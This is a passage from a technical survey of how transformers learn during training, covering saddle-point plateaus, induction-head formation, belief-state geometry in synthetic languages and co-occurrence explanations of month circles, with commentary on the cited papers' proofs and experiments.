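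The focus stage comes next. Because all the embeddings point in the same direction, the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is proportional to $\pi_i \pi_j$, and every token attends most to the frequent one. This helps when the last token is the frequent one, since it tends to repeat, but hurts when the last token is rare. Embeddings that differ only in length can't produce opposite preferences for these two cases, and the frequent token has more influence because it occurs more often and has a longer vector.

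The growing attention then changes the embeddings. Working out its direct effect from their equations shows that it changes the length of token $i$'s vector in proportion to

$$\pi_i\Big(\pi_i - \sum_k \pi_k^2\Big).$$

In the example, this is 0.096 for the frequent token and −0.048 for each rare one. During the dilution stage, the rare tokens' vectors shrink, so their scores shrink and they attend less to the frequent token. Chen and colleagues prove that a weighted difference between the two kinds of embedding then grows exponentially.

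The model still can't tell the rare tokens apart. If their frequencies are exactly equal, it can reach a point where no small disturbance grows exponentially. For three tokens, Chen and colleagues show that changing the two rare frequencies by $+\delta$ and $-\delta$ creates a new direction in which small disturbances grow exponentially, at a rate proportional to $\delta$. Halving the difference would roughly double the length of the plateau. They suggest, but don't prove, that the same cycle then repeats among the remaining tokens.

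### The cycle in experiments

Chen and colleagues tested this sequence of stages on Markov data with four tokens, whose frequencies were 0.75, 0.19, 0.05 and 0.01. The embeddings and readout condensed first. Between steps 350 and 550, all tokens increased their attention to the most frequent one. The other three tokens then reduced that attention, their vectors shortened, and new directions appeared. The pattern repeated with the second most frequent token. These runs used Adam, so they are evidence for the order of the stages but not a test of the growth rates calculated for gradient flow.

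They also trained the same one-layer model on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and on TinyStories. In one WikiText example, they tracked the attention of "continue", the last of six input tokens. Its attention first spread out, then concentrated on whitespace, the most common token, then spread out again and settled on "continue" itself. The vector for whitespace kept growing while those of other tokens shrank for a time. An example from TinyStories looked similar. The vectors of the most frequent tokens occasionally shrank too, which Chen and colleagues attribute to differences between batches.

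These checks show the cycle on natural text, but only in an unusual model. Without a residual connection, the current token can reach the readout only through attention, so the head must learn to attend to its own position before the model can use bigram statistics. In an ordinary transformer, the residual connection carries the current token to the readout from the first step of training. The final stage, in which tokens attend to themselves, may therefore be specific to this architecture. The analysis also leaves out multiple heads, further layers and normalization.

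### Predictors that ignore part of the history

Plateaus also appear when a model has to learn how far back to look. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) studies sequences that each have their own randomly drawn table of transition probabilities. The model can't memorize the tables, so it has to estimate the probabilities by counting within the context. A $k$-gram estimator finds the earlier places where the last $k-1$ tokens occurred and counts which tokens came next.

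After the sequence "b c a b d c a b", a unigram estimator ($k=1$) predicts the next token using only how often each token has occurred, so it gives "b" a probability of 3/8. A bigram estimator ($k=2$) uses the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of "b" and gives "c" and "d" a probability of 1/2 each. A trigram estimator ($k=3$) uses the token that followed the one earlier occurrence of "a b" and gives "d" a probability of 1.

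Let $P_v$ be the true probability of token $v$ given the whole history, and $p_v$ the model's. The gradient for any weight $\theta_i$ is the average over all sequences of

$$\sum_v (p_v - P_v)\, \frac{\partial \log p_v}{\partial \theta_i} .$$

Suppose that "c" follows "b" with probability 0.9 if the token before "b" was "a", and 0.1 if it was "d", and that both cases are equally common. A model that uses only "b" does best by predicting 0.5. Its errors, −0.4 and +0.4, cancel in the gradient unless a small change to the weights would affect the two cases differently.

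Varre, Yüce and Flammarion construct weights for a model with two attention layers where no small change lowers the loss to first order. Each head in the first layer can copy the token a certain distance back, and the second layer compares these copies to find matching histories. To ignore more distant tokens, the heads that would copy them output zero, and the second layer gives those outputs zero weight. The effect of these heads is again a product of two small quantities, the heads' outputs and the second layer's weights on them. Changing only one from zero has no effect, so the gradient for both is zero.

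The exact result needs two limits. The sequence length $T$ must go to infinity, so that the counts give the true probabilities, and so must a scale $c$ of the attention weights, so that attention goes only to exact matches. The bound on the gradient is, up to constants,

$$\sqrt{c}\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert P^{(k)} - \hat p_k \rVert^2 + T\sqrt{c}\,e^{-c},$$

where $\hat p_k$ is the estimate from counting and $P^{(k)}$ is the true probability given the last $k-1$ tokens. Varre and colleagues state that the first term decays exponentially with $T$. But the expected squared error of a frequency estimated from $T$ observations shrinks only like $1/T$. Their conclusion survives, since the bound still goes to zero if $c$ grows in proportion to $T$, though only like $1/\sqrt{T}$.

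A small gradient explains why training would slow down near such a point, but the theorem doesn't show that training goes there, how it leaves or how long it stays. It also doesn't explain the order of the stages. Under some assumptions, a predictor that matches only the token two places back is also near-stationary, and with the random tables, that token is as informative as the previous one. The bigram estimator may come first because it needs only one working head in the first layer, while the alternative needs two.

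In the experiment, the vocabulary had five tokens, each sequence was 32 tokens long, and the best predictor was a trigram estimator. At first, both heads in the first layer attended uniformly to earlier tokens. On the next plateau, both attended to the previous token, and the model behaved like a bigram estimator. Finally, one head switched to the token two places back. In another run with a longer dependence, the plateaus in the test loss matched the losses of estimators that use shorter contexts. The theorem guarantees little for sequences this short, so the agreement is evidence for the theory beyond what the proof covers.

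### Earlier theories of induction heads

The bigram estimator is a statistical form of an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. It needs two layers because the first must record the preceding token at each position.

Theoretical work on how training builds this mechanism started with simpler cases. In 2023, Tian and colleagues analysed a single attention layer, assuming that the output layer learns faster than attention. A 2024 follow-up added a feed-forward network and described how attention first concentrates and later spreads out. Chen and colleagues cite this follow-up as motivation for their study.

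Bietti and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer models on text that mixed ordinary bigrams with words to be copied from the context. According to Han and Ghoshdastidar, Bietti's group observed that the models learned the bigrams before the induction head. The group also showed that a sequence of separate gradient steps can build the head, first on the output matrix and then on the key matrices of the two attention layers.

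Edelman and colleagues (2024) found that transformers trained on in-context Markov chains first make uniform predictions, then use unigram statistics, and then bigram statistics. Varre and colleagues note that Edelman and colleagues' theory covers only one step of gradient descent for two-token vocabularies. Nichani and colleagues (2024) studied how gradient descent forms induction heads when each token depends on particular earlier ones, for very long sequences. Siyu Chen and colleagues (2024) analyzed a setup in which the layers are trained in three stages and the heads start on different tokens, so the plateaus do not occur.

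Varre and colleagues extend this line of work to histories and vocabularies of any size, but their result covers only fixed points in weight space. The earlier proofs follow training itself, though they fix more of the order in advance.

### Why attention can lag behind the readout

Han and Ghoshdastidar's October 2026 paper examines whether that order is necessary. In the letter-detection task from the previous section, the model has one attention score and one output weight for each letter of an alphabet of size $d$, where an output weight combines a value vector with the readout. A single gradient step on the attention scores works reliably only after the output weights have taken a step.

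As in the earlier models, the attention scores get no gradient while the output weights are all equal. If the output weights start at zero, the first step raises the right letter's weight about twice as much as any other, because that letter makes up a larger share of the strings that contain it. The weights are then unequal, so the attention scores begin to get a gradient.

They prove that training only one of the two layers fails for at least one choice of letter, whatever the other layer's fixed weights are. If attention is fixed, $d$ suitably arranged heads would be enough, but a number of order $\sqrt d$ is not, at least if the output weights are not too large. In the order that works (output, attention, output), the attention step must be very large. For 50 letters, an output step of size 24 and a target loss of 0.01, the theorem requires an attention step larger than 21,000. A step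 this large effectively skips the period in which attention would otherwise grow slowly.

In experiments, they compared training orders on six tasks. The test accuracies for three of them were:

| Training order | Letter detection | In-context bigrams | Both of two letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both layers together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Attention only | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| Output only | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
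| Attention, then output | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Output, attention, output | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

The in-context bigram task is the closest to language modelling. It uses cross-entropy and a simplified induction mechanism, with the first attention layer already in place. One output step followed by one attention step was enough for perfect accuracy.

The exception is the task of detecting whether a string contains both of two letters. The model for this task had four heads, and attention took several steps instead of one. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that with several heads, some random output weights already favour a relevant letter, so attention gets a useful signal from the start. If so, training the output first would be less necessary in models with many heads, which include practically all language models.

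### Learning to search a graph

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) applies gradient flow to a more complex procedure, depth-first search. The prompt lists the connections of a directed graph, and the model must find a path by moving from the current node to an unvisited neighbour, or back to the previous node on the path if there are no unvisited neighbours.

A two-layer transformer can carry out this search if its first layer copies information from the preceding token, as in an induction head. In the second layer, one head raises the logits of nodes reachable from the current one and cancels that increase for nodes already visited. Another head gives a smaller boost to the node from which the search arrived, so the model goes back only when it can't go forward.

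Ma and Sojoudi prove that gradient flow can train these two heads. After time $t$, the forward signal grows like $2\log t$ and the backtracking signal like $\log t$. The model trains on a single graph shape, with its nodes relabelled in every possible way, but the proof covers every graph with the same number $N$ of nodes. The worst-case loss is at most a constant times $t^{-(N-1)/N}$.

To get this result, Ma and Sojoudi fix the first layer, the values, the output matrices and the readout, and use no softmax in the second layer. They train only the matrices that determine the second layer's attention scores. The data are so symmetric that these matrices reduce to eight numbers, whose starting values they choose carefully. If the matrices start with all entries equal, the backtracking head never activates under one convention for the slope of the activation function at zero.

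Because so much is already in place, no pair of small weights has to grow together, and there is no long plateau at the start. In the simulation with 16 nodes, the model classified almost all kinds of test state correctly from about time 40 on. The exceptions were states in which the current node also had a connection back to the previous one, and the model got the last of these right only at about time 20,000. In such states both heads favour the previous node, and the forward signal's lead takes that long to overcome the disadvantage because it grows only logarithmically. A long delay before success can therefore occur without a saddle.

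### Several heads and other optimizers

In models with several heads, the heads may activate one after another. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes a simplified attention model in which each head in turn learns the strongest direction of variation in the data that no other head has learned yet, and the loss stays flat in between. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) also finds that heads specialize in stages, in an exactly solvable one-layer model trained on a regression task. In that model, unneeded heads keep adding noise to the output unless the attention function suppresses them.

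The staged pattern depends on the optimizer. According to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), heads with linear attention grow one at a time under gradient flow, but a simplified version of Muon removes this pattern. Muon's steps don't shrink with the gradient, so a weight near a saddle grows at a steady speed instead of exponentially. In the two-weight example, $x$ moving at unit speed would take about 1 unit of time to reach 1, whether it started at 0.001 or 0.000001.

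Adam also enlarges small gradients, yet both Chen and colleagues and Varre and colleagues saw stages when they used it. One possible reason is that Adam divides by the size of recent gradients, including their sampling noise. This noise may not vanish near a saddle, so a small but consistent gradient can remain small after the division.

### How close the theories are to real transformers

The four main analyses simplify different parts of the problem:

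| Analysis | Data | Weights | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Markov chain with one frequent token and equally rare others | All train, but the model has no residual connection | Gradient flow from small random weights |
| Varre and colleagues | A new random transition table for each sequence | Second-layer values and readout fixed | None; the theorem concerns constructed points |
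| Han and Ghoshdastidar | Random strings with one target letter | One score and one output weight per letter | Layers take turns, starting from zero |
| Ma and Sojoudi | One graph shape with all relabellings | Only second-layer attention scores train | Gradient flow from chosen symmetric values |

The analysis by Chen and colleagues comes closest to the joint training of a real model, but it uses the simplest data. The other analyses handle more complex tasks but assume part of the mechanism or the order in which it forms. None of these analyses derives a plateau in a multilayer language model from the statistics of natural text.

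*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of interpretability research, similarly describes the connection between specializing attention heads and saddle-to-saddle dynamics as "not yet fully established in realistic transformers". A direct test would be to train the same model with its initial weights set at different scales. If a saddle causes the plateau, each tenfold reduction in the initial scale should lengthen the plateau by about the same amount under plain gradient descent.

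The shape of the loss curve alone isn't enough to determine whether a model learns abilities gradually or abruptly. Barez and colleagues cite controlled experiments by Singh and colleagues (2024) in which many heads developed induction-like behaviour gradually, and their combined effect produced a sharp transition. Conversely, a large model may acquire many abilities abruptly but at different times, because some are useful more often than others, and the sum of these drops can look like a smooth curve.

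## Experiments on synthetic languages with known structure

A researcher who writes the rules of a language knows which properties of the context matter for prediction and can check whether a trained model encodes them. If a theory predicts a feature that the model does not learn, the theory is wrong at least for that setting. A successful prediction may still not hold for models trained on natural text, because nobody knows how closely the invented rules resemble natural text.

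Experiments on synthetic languages can refute a prediction of the unconstrained features model. When every context has a single next token, as most long contexts do, the model predicts neural collapse: contexts with the same next token share one vector, and these vectors are all equally far apart and encode nothing else the contexts have in common. Yet language models clearly represent other shared properties. To resolve this conflict, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, trained transformers on three small languages.

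### A language of colours and shapes

Each context in the first language has three tokens: an ID number, a shade such as "dark red", and a kind of shape such as "small circle". The next token is one of eight labels, such as "red circle". There are two colours and four shapes, each with three variants, and 800 contexts. Each ID occurs in only one context, so every context is unique and has only one label.

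Zhao and colleagues took the dot product of the final hidden states for every pair of contexts and compared the resulting table with two ideal ones. Each entry in the semantic table is the number of attributes (colour and shape) that the two contexts share. Each entry in the collapsed table is 1 if the two contexts have the same label and 0 otherwise.

After 30 epochs, the largest model, with eight layers and 64-entry hidden states, showed the graded semantic pattern. In some models the correlation with the semantic table came close to 1. Each update used the whole dataset, so 30 epochs were only 30 steps. By epoch 10,000 the semantic pattern had weakened, and the hidden states had moved towards the collapsed pattern. Larger models showed the semantic pattern more strongly early on and moved closer to the collapsed pattern later, so a shortage of dimensions can't explain the semantic phase.

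Pairs with the same label score highest in both tables, and the two tables have a correlation of 0.71, so even a completely collapsed model would seem fairly semantic by these correlations. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only pairs with different labels, among which a collapsed model has no pattern. The semantic signal again rose early and fell later. Collapse was generally strongest in the layers near the readout, while earlier layers could keep the shared attributes.

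The second language imitates simple sentences. The subject and the verb each belong to one of ten classes, and together they determine the class of the object. In the third, brackets mark a tree, and the next word must belong to the same class as the word that governs it. Training on either language produced the same two phases. In the tree language, however, the semantic phase came later, and traces of it remained at epoch 10,000, especially in narrow models. The narrowest had hidden states with 8 entries, too few for 16 equidistant vectors, one for each possible next word.

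The rules of the tree language determine only the class of the next word, so a model can learn the exact word only by memorizing individual contexts. The later phase consists of this memorization.

### Why shared properties come first

Zhao and colleagues reproduced both phases in a much simpler model without attention. Its hidden state is the sum of the context's token embeddings, rescaled to length 1. In the version they analyse, the tokens "red" and "circle" occur directly, and the eight readout rows are fixed and equally far apart.

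A gradient step on one red context changes the embedding of "red" and so moves every other red context too. If each label has $m$ contexts, the first step moves the hidden state of a red circle, before rescaling, roughly in the direction

$$(1 + 2m)\,w_{\text{red circle}} + m\,\big(w_{\text{red square}} + w_{\text{red triangle}} + w_{\text{red star}} + w_{\text{blue circle}}\big).$$

The 1 comes from the ID and the rest from the shared tokens. With $m = 100$, the shared tokens account for 200 of the 201 in the first coefficient. If the starting vectors are small enough to ignore, the resulting arrangement has a correlation of 0.95 with the semantic table.

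Zhao and colleagues prove a version of this for the first step only. Their theorem requires each starting hidden state to be much less aligned with its readout row than two random vectors of the same dimension usually are. But the semantic phase also appeared in simulations with ordinary random starting weights.

The later collapse happens because the rescaling stops the hidden state from growing. The model can then lower the loss further only by turning the hidden state towards the correct readout row, and the loss is lowest when the two point in exactly the same direction. Sums of a colour embedding and a shape embedding can't do this for all eight labels, because they span at most five dimensions and eight equidistant vectors need seven. The model must therefore adjust the ID embeddings, memorizing the contexts one by one. A new context with an unfamiliar ID would probably keep its semantic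 position. According to Zhao and colleagues, the arrangement stays semantic to the end of training if there is no rescaling. Their theorem about the final collapse assumes that training reaches the lowest possible loss.

In the full language, "dark red" and "light red" are separate tokens, but both occur with the same four labels, so gradient descent moves their embeddings in the same direction. Co-occurrence statistics therefore still carry information about tokens even when every context is unique. The unconstrained features model does not capture this because it gives each context its own vector.

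Collapse took thousands of passes through the same data, whereas language models are usually trained on most of their text only a few times. These models may therefore stay in the semantic phase, but Zhao and colleagues leave training on fresh text to future work.

### Beliefs about a hidden process

The attributes in these languages all affect the next token. Other properties of a context affect only later tokens, and nothing in the unconstrained features model encourages a hidden state to encode them. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) used text from hidden Markov models to test whether transformers encode such properties.

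A reader who knows the rules of such a process still can't see its current state. The best the reader can do is keep a belief $\eta$, a list of probabilities for the possible states, and update it by Bayes' rule after each token $x$:

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}} .$$

Here $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability that state $i$ emits $x$ and changes to state $j$, and the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one.

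Mess3 is a process with three states and three tokens. Each belief about its current state is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that can arise form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on text from Mess3 and fitted a linear map from its 64-entry final hidden states to the triangle. The mapped hidden states formed the same fractal. When the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which context, the map sent every context to the centre, so it was not flexible enough to fit arbitrary targets.

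In Mess3 the belief can be worked out from the next-token probabilities, so any good predictor must encode it in some form. A more demanding test is a process that repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. Many of its 36 possible beliefs give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. The transformer encoded these beliefs differently, but Shai and colleagues could see this only when they combined the hidden states of all layers. Distances between beliefs explained 95 percent of the variation in the distances between their encodings, compared with 31 percent for distances between next-token predictions.

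Transformers can therefore learn to encode properties that aren't needed to predict the next token. Later positions attend to earlier hidden states, so the gradient from later predictions also reaches those states. The linear form of the encoding is also a result of training, since Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that solves the three-bit task perfectly without a linear encoding. They did not test whether the model updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) examines the mechanism further by comparing the attention and feed-forward stages of a model trained on Mess3 with predictions derived from optimal updates.

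Natural text presumably depends on many hidden variables. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent processes, each with a three-dimensional hidden state, into a single stream of 432 tokens. Tracking every combination of states would take $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, while tracking a separate belief about each process's state would take only 10. After training, 11 dimensions contained 95 percent of the variance in the transformer's hidden states, compared with the 135 needed if it had tracked every combination.

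They then replaced some tokens with random ones. This links the five beliefs, so tracking them separately loses information. The hidden states still shrank to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of steps and expanded only later. Shai and colleagues interpret this as a bias toward separating the world into parts. It could also be the familiar pattern of learning strong components first, if the separate beliefs account for most of what is predictable. The 95 percent threshold may also miss weak directions that encode the links.

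### Inference with new rules in every sequence

The rules of these processes never change, so a network can store them in its weights. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, the companion to the paper on attention gradients, drew new rules for every sequence. Three of the tasks allow a comparison of architectures:

- **Matching:** a random one-to-one matching links 20 inputs to 20 outputs. The model sees some of the pairs and must predict the partner of a new input. Every unused output is equally likely.
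- **State tracking:** each sequence comes from a new hidden Markov model with five states, whose probabilities appear in a header.
- **Recall:** the model sees pairs of cues and targets, then a cue whose target it must produce.

The score for the first two tasks is the average difference, in bits, between the entropy of the model's predictions and that of the exact Bayesian predictions. Agarwal and colleagues tested transformers, LSTMs, Mamba and MLPs. LSTMs are an older kind of recurrent network, and Mamba is a newer kind whose memory update depends more flexibly on the input. MLPs are plain feed-forward networks.

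| Architecture | Matching (error in bits) | State tracking (error in bits) | Recall (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance level |

A transformer trained on 20 predictions per sequence in the state-tracking task also stayed within 0.03 bits of the Bayesian entropy on sequences with 50 predictions. A variant without attention in its top two layers had an error of 0.0016 bits at 20 predictions and 1.79 bits at 50.

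Bayesian predictions minimize cross-entropy in any architecture, so the results show where training succeeded, but not how. Agarwal and colleagues conjecture that any architecture that selects information by its content has a counterpart to the feedback loop between attention and values, and that this explains why transformers and Mamba develop Bayesian representations while LSTMs don't.

The table gives this only limited support. The LSTM does as well as the others on matching, so exact inference doesn't always need such selection. Agarwal and colleagues reply that matching requires only accumulating evidence, while state tracking requires moving beliefs forward and recall requires looking things up. But there is only one task for each ability, so this explanation mostly restates the results. The results also depend heavily on details of the set-up. Another transformer of almost the same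 size had a state-tracking error of only 0.000075 bits, about 650 times smaller than the error in the table.

Other experiments conflict with the conjecture more directly. Shai and colleagues linearly decoded all five beliefs from LSTMs and simpler recurrent networks, and *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports belief geometry across architectures. Those networks learned fixed processes, so the LSTM in the table may have failed because it couldn't apply rules from a header, not because it couldn't track beliefs.

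The training record provides some better evidence. In the matching task, first-layer attention settled early while the value representations kept improving, as predicted in the gradient paper. However, attention weights close to 1 would produce the same pattern, and the architecture comparison didn't measure gradients.

### Where training misses the best prediction

Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, found a limit to what training achieves. Their sequences pair numbers, either by a rotation, which adds a fixed amount to each number modulo 16, or at random. Each kind makes up half of the sequences. If 3 is paired with 5 and 7 with 9, the probability of a rotation is already 94 percent, because both pairs differ by 2. A transformer with 2.8 million weights came within 0.12 bits of the Bayesian entropy, and one with 152 million came within 0.005 bits.

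They then gave the numbers new random names in every sequence and listed the order of the names in a header. The error rose to 1.28 bits and was still 1.17 bits in a model with 316 million weights. When the random names stayed the same in all sequences, the error was only 0.009 bits.

The difficulty is in combining decoding with addition. A model trained only to decode the header reached 100 percent accuracy, but one trained to decode it and then add reached only 18.6 percent, where guessing would give 6.25 percent. Changing names did no harm when the special matchings swapped symbols in pairs, because a model can detect a swap by recognizing an earlier symbol, without arithmetic. The exact Bayesian prediction minimizes the loss in every version, so knowing the minimum isn't enough to predict what gradient descent will learn.

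### Another solution to the majority task

A trained transformer can also solve a task by a different method from the one theorists construct. In the majority task, a model is given a row of zeros and ones and must output whether there are more ones than zeros. Merrill and colleagues proved in 2022 that a one-layer transformer can do this. Their hand-chosen weights make attention uniform, so the head averages the tokens and a classifier checks whether the average is above one half.

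A small study of the same task found that training never led to those weights. The model had a single head and one-dimensional embeddings, and it averaged the head's outputs over all positions before classifying. After training with Adam on rows of 11 tokens, it classified rows of 301 perfectly in all ten runs, but each token attended more to tokens equal to itself. The attention scores were about 0.55 between equal tokens and −0.55 between different ones, which gives an equal token about three times the weight of a different one.

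A short calculation can explain this ratio. Let ones have the value 1 and zeros the value −1, let $p$ be the share of ones and $q = 1 - p$ the share of zeros, and let $a$ be the weight of an equal token relative to a different one. The averaged output is

$$p\,\frac{ap - q}{ap + q} + q\,\frac{p - aq}{p + aq} .$$

An even split gives an output of zero for any $a$, so the same threshold works at every length. For the closest vote among 11 tokens, 6 to 5, the output is 0.091 with uniform attention. It peaks at 0.113 when $a \approx 3.01$, a score gap of 1.10, which matches the trained models. Close votes have the smallest margins, so they contribute most of the cross-entropy gradient late in training. Training therefore rewards a wide margin as well as the correct answer, which was all Merrill and colleagues needed.

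Plain stochastic gradient descent did no better than chance with one-entry embeddings. Training on rows of even length lowered average accuracy to 71 percent because about 22 percent of the rows were ties, which were labeled 0 despite having no majority. Removing the ties restored accuracy to 96 percent.

### A hidden variable in natural-looking text

All these languages are far simpler than English. To get closer to natural text, Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had the language model Gemma-2-2B write 400,000 short documents while adding one of eight fixed directions to its hidden states at each token. The active direction changed about every 20 tokens, always to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea could compute the exact Bayesian belief about the current direction, having controlled the directions and had access to the model that wrote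 the text.

A new transformer with 110 million weights, trained only on the text, partly encoded this belief. A linear map from its hidden states explained 49 percent of the variation in the belief and identified the active direction 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent for the exact Bayesian observer. Most of this success came from recognizing each direction's effects on the text. A linear map from the hidden states of a second model, whose training text jumped between directions at random instead of following the ring, explained 41 percent of the variation on the same documents.

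The arrangement of the eight states also reflected the ring, though only modestly. Jerpelea averaged the hidden states for each direction, using only the text before the first change, and measured how well the averages fitted a circle. The true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. With that order, the circle explained 38 percent of the variation between the averages, compared with an average of 2/7, or about 29 percent, over all possible orders.

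Results are harder to check when researchers did not build the variable into the training data themselves. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a search for similar shapes in large pretrained models, where the true hidden states are unknown, and calls its findings preliminary.

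## Measurements on language models during and after pretraining

Nobody knows the rules behind natural text, but researchers can count how often its words occur together and check whether a trained model reflects those counts. One of the most precise predictions of this kind concerns the months, whose vectors in several language models lie roughly on a circle in calendar order. Karkada and colleagues derive this arrangement for word vectors in their 2026 paper on symmetry in language statistics.

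### Twelve months on a circle

The derivation uses the matrix $M$ that nearly determines word2vec's vectors. Each entry of $M$ measures how much more often than chance two words occur near each other. Assume that the entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are, counting the shorter way around the year. The entry for January and February is then the same as the entry for November and December. $C(d)$ denotes the entry for two months that are $d$ months apart, where $d$ runs from 0 to 6.

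Each row of the 12-by-12 table of months is now the row above it, shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a table are waves. Number the months from 0 to 11 and take the wave $\cos(2\pi km/12)$, which completes $k$ cycles a year. Multiplying it by the table gives

$$\sum_{s=-5}^{6} C(|s|)\,\cos\frac{2\pi k(m+s)}{12} = \lambda_k \cos\frac{2\pi k m}{12},$$

$$\lambda_k = C(0) + 2\sum_{d=1}^{5} C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi k d}{12} + (-1)^k\, C(6).$$

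The wave keeps its shape because months equally far before and after month $m$ have the same entry, so the sine terms cancel. The sine wave with the same $k$ has the same eigenvalue, so the waves come in pairs from $k=1$ to $k=5$.

If the vectors have enough dimensions and no eigenvalue is negative, the dot products of the months' vectors equal the entries of the table. This fixes the vectors up to a rotation. Each pair of waves supplies two coordinates for month $m$:

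$$\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_k}{6}}\,\Big(\cos\frac{2\pi k m}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k m}{12}\Big).$$

For $k=1$ this is a circle with the months in order, 30 degrees apart. For $k=2$ the months go around twice, in steps of 60 degrees. (The wave with $k=0$ is constant and only shifts all the vectors together.)

The symmetry alone doesn't determine which circle is largest. If $C(0)=1$ and $C$ halves with each month of distance, the eigenvalues for $k=1$, 2 and 3 are 1.98, 0.98 and 0.61, so the calendar circle is the largest. If each month instead co-occurred mostly with the month half a year away, the largest circles would put January and July at the same point. Predicting a calendar circle therefore also requires co-occurrence to fall with distance.

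*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) checked the assumption on 17 million tokens of Wikipedia. Replacing each entry with the average for its distance reproduced 87 percent of the variation among the entries. Neighbouring months were typically 31 degrees apart on the first circle and 66 on the second. The cosine similarity between the months' actual and predicted coordinates was 0.96, compared with 0.35 for shuffled labels.

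They also generalize the argument to other symmetries. For stars and other objects in the sky, the waves on a circle become spherical harmonics, their equivalent on a sphere. These patterns appeared in the expected order in the hidden states of five of the seven language models they examined.

### What is proved and what only matches

The proof covers word vectors that factor $M$ and relies on the earlier result that word2vec approximately learns such vectors. It does not cover transformers, which Karkada and colleagues examined experimentally. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts of the form "The month of the year is January" and recorded the hidden state at the last token. The two strongest directions in these states showed the circle, and the third added the twice-a-year wave, which bends the circle into a saddle.

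The theory also matched Gemma's hidden states for the years 1700 to 2020. Because a span of years has two ends, the theory predicts an open curve with ripples rather than a closed loop, and the hidden states formed such a curve. For US states, the strongest patterns varied slowly across the map.

The hidden states also contained structure that the theory leaves out. Gemma splits years into digits, so years with the same last digits had similar hidden states. For U.S. states, the strongest pattern picked out names that take two tokens, such as West Virginia, and Karkada and colleagues set it aside. Even for word vectors, they can usually predict only the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves, not their absolute sizes, because the real $M$ has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones.

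The word "May" shows a larger gap between the theory and a transformer. Its other meaning, as a verb, pulls its vector off the circle of months. When Gemma received the word alone, this distortion persisted through all the layers, but with the full prompt it faded over successive layers. A theory that gives each word one vector can't explain this use of context.

Nava and Wyart (2026) derive category hierarchies in a similar way in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. They assume that co-occurrence falls with distance in WordNet, a database that links each concept to more general ones. In an idealized tree whose branches each split in two, swapping the two halves of a branch leaves the table of co-occurrences unchanged. Some eigenvectors therefore take opposite signs on the two halves. Broader splits have larger leading eigenvalues, so plants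 separate from animals before birds separate from fish. In the readout of Gemma 2B, the strongest patterns aligned with these predictions much better than they did with shuffled words.

Two explanations fit the finished model, so its geometry can't show which one is correct. Park and colleagues had predicted that the vector for "animal" should be perpendicular to the difference between "bird" and "animal", because a model should be able to change the kind of animal without changing whether something is an animal. Nava and Wyart found almost the same right angles in vectors computed from their co-occurrence model alone.

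*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether the circle of weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B represents continuous time. If it did, a late hour on Monday should lie much of the way to Tuesday. Clock times did shift the hidden states in the right direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" shifted them about as far. Moving the hidden state halfway to the next day had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. These results count against treating positions between the weekdays as meaningful. They don't contradict the co-occurrence argument, which explains only where the seven weekdays lie.

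### Removing the direct co-occurrences

To find out whether the counts for pairs of months cause the circle, Karkada and colleagues changed them. They set the entries of $M$ for all pairs of months to zero, the value for words that occur together exactly as often as chance would predict. They then computed 1,000-dimensional vectors for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products came close to the co-occurrence values that the researchers had erased. (They left "May" out of this analysis because of its two meanings.)

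The paper's abstract describes the test as removing all sentences in which two months occur together, but the experiment changed the table instead of the text. Deleting the sentences would make the months occur together less often than chance predicts, pushing the entries towards −2 instead of zero. It would also remove all the other words in those sentences from the counts.

The circle survives because many other words carry information about the season. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Vectors with limited dimensions keep only the strongest patterns in the whole table, and the season is a strong pattern because it affects many words. In Karkada and colleagues' model, the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. The alteration always changes 144 entries, so with enough seasonal words it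 hardly affects the leading eigenvectors. In the real data, ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, whereas the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

For word vectors, this is a causal test, and it shows that the circle can form without the direct counts used in the simple derivation. The more general account, in which the season influences a large part of the vocabulary, fits this result better. But Karkada and colleagues did not retrain a language model, so the test can't show which statistics were necessary for Gemma to learn its circle.

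### Retraining on altered text
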